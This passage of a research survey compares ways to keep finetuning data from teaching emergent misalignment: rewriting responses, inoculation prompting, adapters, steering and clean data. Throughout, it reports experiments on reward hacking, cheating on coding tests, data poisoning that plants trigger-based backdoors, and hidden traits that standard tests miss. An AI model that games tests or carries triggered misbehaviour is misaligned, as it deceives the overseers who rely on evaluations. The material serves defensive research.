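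Azarbal and colleagues also finetuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. For every model, however, removing the system prompt from the training data led to more hacking than keeping it. They take this as evidence that a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o mini can't be the whole explanation. The evidence would be stronger with models from another company, since hidden traits can transfer between some OpenAI models.

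A rewriter told to remove hacks would find none in the code. If its instructions also covered the reasoning, it could cut the passages about satisfying wrong tests, which would probably help. Readers of the post suggested rewriting the reasoning or training on the code alone, but the researchers ran neither experiment. One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of reasoning texts that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o mini and by 70% in the other models. The rewriter would have to remove the idea as well as the words, because changing "pass the tests" to "meet the expected outputs" might satisfy a keyword check but would leave the plan to cheat in place.

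*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents, which act through software tools. A model wrote the training data under a prompt that asked for adversarial actions, and removing those actions did not remove the misalignment they had caused. The paper hypothesizes that the prompt influenced the whole dataset, perhaps including its word choice. To test this, it proposes replacing the names of tools and their arguments with random synonyms, which would also test rewriting directly. Until someone runs that test, developers should at least add the prompts behind the original responses to their provenance records.

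### Misalignment that partial cleaning can hide

In the cases so far, a rewriter would have had little or nothing to find. More often it will find most of the bad responses and miss some. Wang (2026) reports that models can learn reward hacking even when only a small fraction of finetuning examples contain it. The missed responses can also make a model misbehave only in certain situations, which standard tests may not cover.

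Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard open questions, and it scored the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The researchers then added a mention of fish or the sea to the same questions. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to the standard questions, especially when more of the recipes were poisonous.

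This dataset resembles the output of a rewriter that has corrected every poisonous recipe except the fish dishes. A real rewriter could fail similarly if it had little knowledge of one programming language or one class of drugs. The remaining bad rows would then share a topic, and the student could learn to misbehave when that topic came up.

In a second experiment, the researchers finetuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. They tested the models with the standard questions alone, and again with a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

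| Model | Ordinary prompts, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, reducing the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly changed the rate in the Python format. This probably overstates the danger of incomplete rewriting, because the harmless examples were all chat. All the code in the dataset was therefore insecure, and anything that looked like code reliably signalled bad behaviour. A rewriter would have replaced insecure code with secure code, so the student would also have been trained on good responses to coding prompts.

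The researchers also tried to repair GPT-4o after finetuning it on insecure code alone. Training it on another 10,000 chat examples reduced the rate of misaligned answers to nearly zero on ordinary prompts and to 0.41% in the Python format. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

Their explanation is that finetuning on bad data shifts the model's behaviour everywhere and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those in the data. Harmless examples mostly counteract the general shift. None of these experiments involved rewriting responses, so they only suggest a risk for rewriting. *Correct, Don't Delete* corrected responses but tested for misalignment only with the standard questions.

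### Clean rows that create a backdoor

The fish recipes and insecure code cause misalignment without any harmless data mixed in. But in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the bad rows had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

In the main experiment, a Qwen3-8B teacher instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. A student finetuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A student finetuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

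Longer training doesn't explain the change. A student trained for just as many steps on the original 5,000 lists still gave no German answers, and training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists without clean data produced at most 4% German answers. The researchers found the same pattern with two kinds of data that don't involve hidden signals. In one experiment, they paired Michael's name with bird names obsolete since the nineteenth century and measured how often the student adopted the manner of that period. In the other, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, then tested whether it also labelled other digits as 7 when they had the patch.

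| Bad rows | Clean rows added | Trait with the trigger, before | Trait with the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from the German teacher | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 obsolete bird names | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 mislabelled digits | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird figures are less certain than the others because the researchers found their judge model lenient.

The effect also occurred with misalignment. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers under a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% with the grading-script prompt but was 4.5% with the normal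 one. The rates for the finetuned models are the highest each run reached during training, so they may be somewhat inflated.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad rows, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appears together with the trigger (Michael's name), so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, because this requires a smaller change. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the trait stays out of sight. The clean rows contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The expected strength of the trait when the trigger appears in an ordinary question, as a share of the teacher's, is

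$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean rows. The constant $a$ measures how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and $c$ how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. The last quantity, $q$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean rows resemble the bad ones. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad rows alone give $L = 1/31.3$, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean rows of the same kind ($q = 1$) raises it to 76%, while unrelated rows ($q = 0$) leave it at 3%. These values are close to the measured ones, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the model. It also fails to explain why a large enough number of bad rows, about 50,000, could teach Google's Gemma 3 4B the German backdoor without any clean data.

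Rewriting is risky because rewritten rows closely resemble the originals by design. In the bird experiment, the effect was strongest when the clean rows gave the modern names of the same species. A rewriter that updated most of the old names would produce such rows. General instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment and a smaller effect with reward hacking.

However, a backdoor can form this way only if the remaining bad rows share something that the rewritten rows lack. If a rewriter misses rows at random, many rewritten rows will pair Michael's name in the prompt with a good response, which weakens the link between his name and bad responses. The worst case is a rewriter that fails on every row with a particular feature. Clarke and colleagues did not test a rewriter, and most of their experiments finetuned small models with LoRA.

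In the German experiment, about 500 bad rows among 100,000 clean ones were enough for Qwen3-8B to learn the backdoor. Removing the names from every prompt reduced German answers to 0% in all nine versions the researchers tried. They suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the source of an example, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources. A rewriter could do this to the prompts while editing the responses, but nobody has tested this as a defence.

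### Testing the finetuned model

Because of these effects, checking the rewritten text can't replace testing the model. Intuition about what a dataset will teach is also unreliable. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, surveyed experts failed to predict that finetuning on narrow harmful data would cause broad misalignment.

Some of the tests should use prompts far from the training data. The eight open questions do this, but a developer can test a wider range of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark of 3,202 items divided by type of misbehaviour. For each finetuned model, it leaves out items that share a subject or behaviour with the training data, so the rest measure how far the misbehaviour has spread. For one dataset of sycophantic answers, 53.8% of the items remained.

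Other tests should use prompts that resemble the training data. The simplest way is to ask each open question twice, once plainly and once with a feature of the data added, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fish. Someone who has only the finished model may not know which features to try. A developer who rewrote the data has the original rows and can look for topics, names and formats that are common among the rows that failed a check or needed several attempts. The added feature doesn't have to match the training data exactly. In Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, the finetuned model gave 9.5% misaligned answers under a system prompt that only resembled the one from training, compared with 15.7% under the original prompt and 5.0% for the model before finetuning.

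The tests should also cover the kind of work the model will do. Dubiński and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which safety training on chat prompts removed a model's misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. For a model finetuned on rewritten code, the tests would include general questions, the same questions in a coding format, new programming problems and longer tasks with tools.

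Detecting rare misbehaviour requires many samples. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each answer, the chance that $n$ independent answers show no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$. At the rate of 0.41% that remained after the repair with chat data, a developer would miss the problem about 66% of the time with 100 answers and about 4% of the time with 800. The developer should also report results for each question separately, because an average can hide one question on which the model often misbehaves.

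To interpret the results, the developer needs the scores of the original model and of one finetuned on the unrewritten data. Epifano made both comparisons, and tested medical advice as well as general behaviour. Three judge models scored the answers to the open questions. The alignment scores from two of them had a correlation of 0.95, so the choice of judge made little difference for this kind of data.

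If the model fails, the developer has to find the rows responsible, which may look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses data attribution to find them. In models misaligned by training on insecure code, its method ranked an insecure example above a closely matched secure one up to 86.5% of the time. That is better than Epifano's attempts at attribution, but still far from perfect. Scoring each row separately may also miss effects like those in the German experiment, where the result depended on the other data.

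For the same reason, the final test should use a model finetuned on the complete mixture the developer plans to use. In one set of runs, Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 number lists and varied the share that came from the German teacher. The student never answered Michael in German when all the lists came from that teacher, but it answered him in German 58.7% of the time when only 30% of the lists did. A developer who tested a suspect batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding good data.

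## Rewriting compared with changing the prompt or the training process

The student trains on whatever new text the rewriter puts into every row. Inoculation prompting avoids this by changing the prompts and leaving the responses alone. Tan and colleagues published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who had been testing the same idea, published it separately that month and used the same name at Daniel Tan's suggestion.

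### Asking for the trait during training

Suppose again that a developer has the maths answers in capitalised Spanish and wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer writes a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and adds it to every row. The developer then finetunes the model as usual on the unchanged responses, and removes the prompt before people use the model.

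Tan and colleagues propose that asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt makes it unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Training pushes a token up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. To simplify, treat the language and the letter case of an answer as two separate choices. If the model would answer an English question in Spanish 1% of the time, the push toward Spanish is 0.99. With a system prompt that asks for Spanish, the model might answer in Spanish 90% of the time, and the push falls to 0.10. The push toward capitals stays large because the prompt doesn't mention them.

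Wichers and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula. Let $T(M, C)$ be the strength of a trait in model $M$ under prompt $C$. The model is $M$ before finetuning and $M'$ after it, $C_0$ is the ordinary prompt and $C_s$ is the inoculation prompt. If finetuning brings the trait under $C_s$ to the level $T^*$ found in the responses, then

$$T(M', C_0) - T(M, C_0) = k\,\big[T^* - T(M, C_s)\big]$$

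where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. If the responses score 100 for Spanish and the prompt already brings the model to 90, finetuning adds only 10 points, even when all of the change carries over. The researchers estimated $k$ for 32 combinations of trait, data and prompt in GPT-4.1 mini, and it was usually close to 1.

The formula predicts that a prompt will suppress a trait better if it draws out more of the trait before finetuning. In four tests, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues tested the explanation with an invented association. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when its system prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then finetuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish when called Bob. When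 they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to link Alice with German, the same prompt did not stop it from answering in German when called Bob.

One result from Wichers and colleagues fits less well. Before finetuning, none of their prompts made Qwen2-7B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, cheat on coding tests, yet the same prompts reduced cheating after finetuning. Perhaps the model learned to follow the prompts during finetuning.

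### What the prompts achieved

On the Spanish data, inoculation almost eliminated Spanish from GPT-4.1's answers to general chat prompts. The model still often wrote in capitals, but less than after ordinary finetuning, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. They report that Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem, but only 35% of its answers were in capitalised English under a standard system prompt, compared with 75% when the prompt also included an instruction to be concise. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the choice of test prompt. Translating the data correctly into English should avoid the drop in capitalisation, because the student would be trained on capitalised answers under the ordinary prompt throughout.

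In tests on emergent misalignment, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers from models finetuned on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unpopular tastes. With insecure code, prompts containing the word "malicious" brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect. A prompt that described the assistant as a code writer without mentioning errors had no effect.

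Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with training on clean data. They finetuned models on programs that cheat by returning the one output the visible test checks, and a reference model on correct programs. A perfect rewriter would turn the first dataset into the second, so the reference model represents the best result rewriting could achieve.

Inoculated models solved more problems and cheated less than models finetuned on the same programs without inoculation. With two of the four prompts, the model did better than before finetuning, although every training answer was a cheat. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and instruction following from these answers. But a prompt can't teach a method that is missing from the data, whereas a rewriter that corrects the programs adds that method.

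Another of their experiments favours inoculation. They selected restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. A model finetuned on these reviews learned to base its ratings on whether a review mentioned ambiance, so its accuracy fell when the researchers reversed the pattern. Inoculating the model by telling it about the pattern during training recovered most of the lost accuracy. A rewriter would have found nothing to fix in the responses, because every rating was correct for its review and the problem came from how the reviews were selected.

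The same advantage applies to other traits that no single response shows. When Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on numbers from a teacher model that loved owls, it named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even when they told the model to hate owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. For the backdoor in insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" worked without naming the trigger. The developer didn't have to know which rows were bad, but did have to suspect a backdoor of this kind.

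### Insecure code

The choice between the two methods matters most when the data teaches a harmful skill. Suppose a user asks for a web page that looks up customers by name, and the code in the response pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so an attacker could type a command of their own. A rewriter would change the code so that the database treats the name only as a value to search for. A student finetuned on such rewrites learns to write secure code, and the data no longer contains the behaviour that caused the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues did nearly this as a control. They finetuned a model on very similar code without the flaws, and it did not become misaligned.

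Inoculation leaves the flawed program in the data. The inoculated model rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions, but even without an inoculation prompt, it still wrote highly insecure code on tasks like those in training. It also did so, to a lesser degree, on two other sets of programming problems. The researchers suggest this happened because their prompt targeted malice in general, not the flaws in the code.

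A developer who wants a coding assistant should rewrite the code in the finetuning data, because inoculation would produce an assistant that is polite but writes insecure code. The eight open questions would not reveal this problem.

But some developers might want a model that writes insecure code, for example to test whether a vulnerability scanner finds realistic flaws. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the criterion $h$ would reject every response that shows this skill, so even the smallest permitted rewrite would remove what the developers want to teach. Inoculation offers a way to teach the model to write flawed programs without also teaching it to talk about enslaving humans.

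Other skills also require behaviour that a developer would not want elsewhere. A poker player has to bluff, and a novelist's villain has to threaten people convincingly. If a rewriter removes deception from the poker data, the remaining examples show bad poker. The researchers did test a milder case, the unpopular tastes. Inoculated models largely kept their odd preferences but gave misaligned answers much less often. Inoculation suits these cases because the developer objects to the behaviour spreading, not to the behaviour itself. Keeping the narrow behaviour is no advantage if it is dangerous wherever it appears.

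A wanted trait can overlap with an unwanted one without depending on it. Wichers and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the prompt also raised the model's empathy, which by their formula left less for finetuning to add. For example, if the responses score 80 for empathy and the prompt raises the model's score from 40 to 70, finetuning adds about 10 points instead of 40. When the traits were playfulness and brevity, which overlap less, inoculation removed the brevity and kept nearly all the playfulness. A rewriter would also have to decide which warm phrases count as playful, but it could decide case by case.

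### Inoculated and rewritten versions of the same data

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' work on stratified inoculation, although they did not set out to test rewriting. They wanted clean data as a baseline, and in five of their six setups they made it by having GPT-5.4 mini rewrite the responses to remove the unwanted trait and keep the wanted one. They trained one model on the original responses, one on the same responses with an inoculation prompt, and one on the rewrites. The table gives each trait's mean score, from 0 to 100, when the model has an ordinary assistant prompt.

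| Trait | Untreated | Inoculated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted: capital letters | 90.5 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Wanted: French | 27.5 | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| Unwanted: poetic style | 71.6 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Wanted: stated confidence | 85.2 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Unwanted: dangerous sports advice | 86.1 | 69.6 | 26.7 |
| Wanted: historical background | 83.5 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| Unwanted: reckless financial advice | 94.5 | 84.2 | 4.8 |
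| Wanted: technical terms | 89.5 | 87.6 | 83.1 |
| Unwanted: dangerous medical advice | 97.5 | 83.8 | 18.1 |
| Wanted: advice tied to conditions | 84.8 | 81.5 | 87.1 |

For style, inoculation worked almost as well as rewriting. For harmful advice, it barely changed the narrow behaviour, even though the prompts named that behaviour directly ("You give reckless financial advice"). This may be because the test questions resembled the training questions, whereas the prompts used to test capitals and poetry came from a different source. Rewriting also preserved the wanted trait better than inoculation did in four of the five setups. The exception was technical terms, perhaps because prudent advice needs less jargon.

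The gap was smaller for broad misalignment. On the financial data, the misaligned-answer rate was 81.0% without treatment, 28.4% with inoculation and 17.4% with rewriting. On the sports data, the rates were 40.9%, 17.2% and 4.0%. The financial result for rewriting is uncertain because only about 240 of the 1,200 answers from each model trained on rewritten data were coherent enough to count, compared with about 650 after inoculation. The rate was 3.3% before any finetuning, so even the rewritten financial data may have increased misalignment.

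The experiment favours rewriting in several ways. The researchers discarded any pair of responses if a judge found that too much of the unwanted trait remained or too much other content had changed. GPT-5.4 mini removed capitals and poetry that it had added itself, which probably made these traits easy to undo. In the financial and medical setups, the judge model that approved the rewrites also scored the finetuned models. A developer with messier data should expect worse results from rewriting, but the gap on harmful advice is too large for these advantages to explain easily.

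### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model has still trained on the unwanted trait and can still show it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the misaligned answers of a model inoculated on insecure code. The prompt "You write secure code" also brought some of them back, even though the training data showed the opposite. A model finetuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes likewise seemed well aligned until the system prompt mentioned a class on cybersecurity.

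In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers in three setups. They found that after inoculation, the trait could return with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", and with prompts that only shared its grammar or some of its keywords. An ordinary user could write such a prompt without meaning to trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues had found the same weakness in their work on conditional misalignment.

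In the French data from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, an inoculated model trained with 5% clean examples scored 11.5 for capitals under the ordinary assistant prompt, but averaged 31.1 across six other kinds of prompt, none of which asked for capitals. The model finetuned on rewritten data, whose training had never linked capitals with any prompt, scored 4.6 under the ordinary prompt and averaged 2.7 across the other six.

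Inoculation can make the wanted trait conditional too. The training prompt accompanies everything the model learns, so the model may show the wanted trait mainly when that prompt is present, which means a low $k$ in the formula. This effect may explain why the score for stated confidence fell from 85.2 to 71.3 with inoculation, although the prompt asked only for poetic prose.

Inoculation also has smaller drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Small changes in wording could also ruin the effect. When the goal was to stop a model from agreeing with wrong answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In some settings, the protection seemed to weaken as training went on.

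Despite these problems, inoculation takes far less computation than rewriting. For the 150-token maths row from the earlier estimate, a six-token prompt adds about 4% to the computation of finetuning, while rewriting with a model of the same size adds 89%. The researchers also found no significant loss of performance on the tasks when they inoculated data that was already clean, though one model became worse at following instructions. A developer can therefore use the method as a precaution. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

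### Adding a few clean examples

Stratified inoculation is meant to fix the conditional behaviour by showing the model what to do when nobody asks for the trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues took a clean 5% of the examples and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. These examples had varied prompts, including ordinary assistant prompts, requests for the opposite behaviour and irrelevant statements about subjects such as honey. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

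The table compares misaligned-answer rates on harmful advice. Both forms of inoculation used the same clean examples.

| Data | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All responses clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Sports | 11.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Medical | 29.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

The differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Stratified inoculation also reduced the narrow behaviour, which ordinary inoculation had mostly left in place. The score for reckless financial advice fell from 76.7 to 17.4, compared with 4.8 for fully rewritten data.

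In all three of these setups, the clean examples were rewrites, so the method combined rewriting with inoculation, and only 250 of 5,000 responses needed a clean version. This is useful when corrections are expensive, for instance because a doctor has to check each one. The checking has to be strict, because the unwanted trait became much more common when the researchers put uncorrected responses among the clean ones. Inoculating some clean responses by mistake did little harm.

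Models trained with stratified inoculation can still show the unwanted trait, a weakness that full rewriting avoids. The French model scored 90.6 for capitals when given the original inoculation prompt. Across the six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the trait, the financial model scored 28.6 for reckless advice, compared with 3.9 after full rewriting.

### Replacing the prompt with an adapter or a new token

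Two later methods replace the English prompt with something that users can't type. Riché and colleagues use an adapter, a small set of additional weights like those in LoRA. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, the second needs to learn less of it to fit the data. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

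The adapter also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, researchers finetuned a model on French text encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. The model couldn't write in the cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the finetuning data contained no readable French. A simple program could decode this text, so a developer who knew the cipher would do better to rewrite the data.

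The simplest form of the adapter produced no new triggers in the three setups the researchers checked, but on average over nine setups it retained less of the wanted trait than an inoculation prompt did. Two versions with adjustable strength retained more of it but brought back some triggers. The confidence intervals are wide. The method did worse when Africa and Holmes tried it on sports advice. It made the inoculation prompt a weaker trigger in two of three models but erased the wanted trait.

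One inoculation method adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and trains it to stand for the unwanted trait, using about 1,000 pairs of answers with and without the trait. The model's weights stay frozen during this step. The method then finetunes the model with the token as the inoculation prompt, together with clean examples, and removes the token before anyone uses the model. Where the test was informative, typing the English description of the trait produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the token.

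The trait is still in the model. It returned when the researchers put the token back, and an automated search using the model's weights found typed prompts that partly restored it in two of three models. On OLMo, the method also lost part of the wanted trait, which appeared in 15–49% of answers, compared with about 50% after stratified inoculation. The method failed on agreement with wrong answers and on harassment. It failed on harassment partly because most of the models were abusive whenever prompted to be, so there was no hidden trigger to remove.

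Africa and Holmes also tested a method that removes the trait instead of hiding it. It directs the learning from harmful examples into separate weights, which the developer then deletes. Less of the unwanted trait remained in 11 of 12 comparisons on their main tasks, but the method often removed wanted behaviour too. On sports advice, Gemma kept the wanted historical background in only 13% of its answers, compared with 89% with the new token. Deleting weights, like deleting rows, can therefore remove wanted traits along with unwanted ones when both come from the same examples.

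### Steering activations and adding clean data

Activation steering during training uses the same idea as inoculation. The developer adds a steering vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during finetuning, so that the model shows the trait without learning it. The developer then removes the vector after training. Another technique removes the unwanted concept from the activations instead. In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, adding the vector gave one of the better trade-offs among the existing methods, while removing the concept did less well on average. Adding the vector also worked in two of three setups where prompts could not bring out the trait. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a company's finetuning service usually don't have. The developer must also be able to find a vector for the trait, which is easier for flattery than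 for a subtle error in one kind of program.

Adding clean data leaves every bad row in place and relies on good examples to outweigh them, so a few are not enough. In the financial setup of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, replacing 5% of the responses with clean ones lowered the misaligned-answer rate only from 81.0% to 76.0%. The clean examples also have to show the wanted skill. In the French setup, the researchers made 10% of the data clean and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. The model scored 61–69 for French when the clean answers were in French, even if they came from a different dataset, but about 2 for one dataset when they were ordinary English answers. Unlike rewriting, adding data doesn't require a new version of any existing response. However, adding harmless examples can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present, as the experiments with insecure code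 and chat showed.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | What the developer must know | Main costs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The responses | How to recognise the trait in one response, and what to keep | Running a rewriter on the data and checking its output | The rewriter's own traits and any bad rows it missed; skills that depend on the trait are lost |
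| Inoculation prompting | The training prompts | A description that brings out the trait | A few tokens per row and tests of wording | The trait under related prompts, often the narrow behaviour, and sometimes a weaker wanted trait |
| Stratified inoculation | The training prompts and the share of clean rows | The same description, and which rows are certainly clean | Finding or rewriting a small clean set | The trait when someone asks for it |
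| Inoculation adapter | The weights attached during training | Examples of the trait alone | Training a second adapter | Few triggers, but a weaker wanted trait |
| New token | The vocabulary and the training prompts | Pairs of answers with and without the trait | Training the token and collecting clean rows | A hidden trait that the token can restore |
| Activation steering | The activations during training | A vector that produces the trait | Access to the model's internals | Usually more of the trait than the simplest adapter leaves |
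| Added clean data | The mixture of rows | What good answers look like | Collecting and training on more rows | Every bad row, and possibly triggers that resemble those rows |
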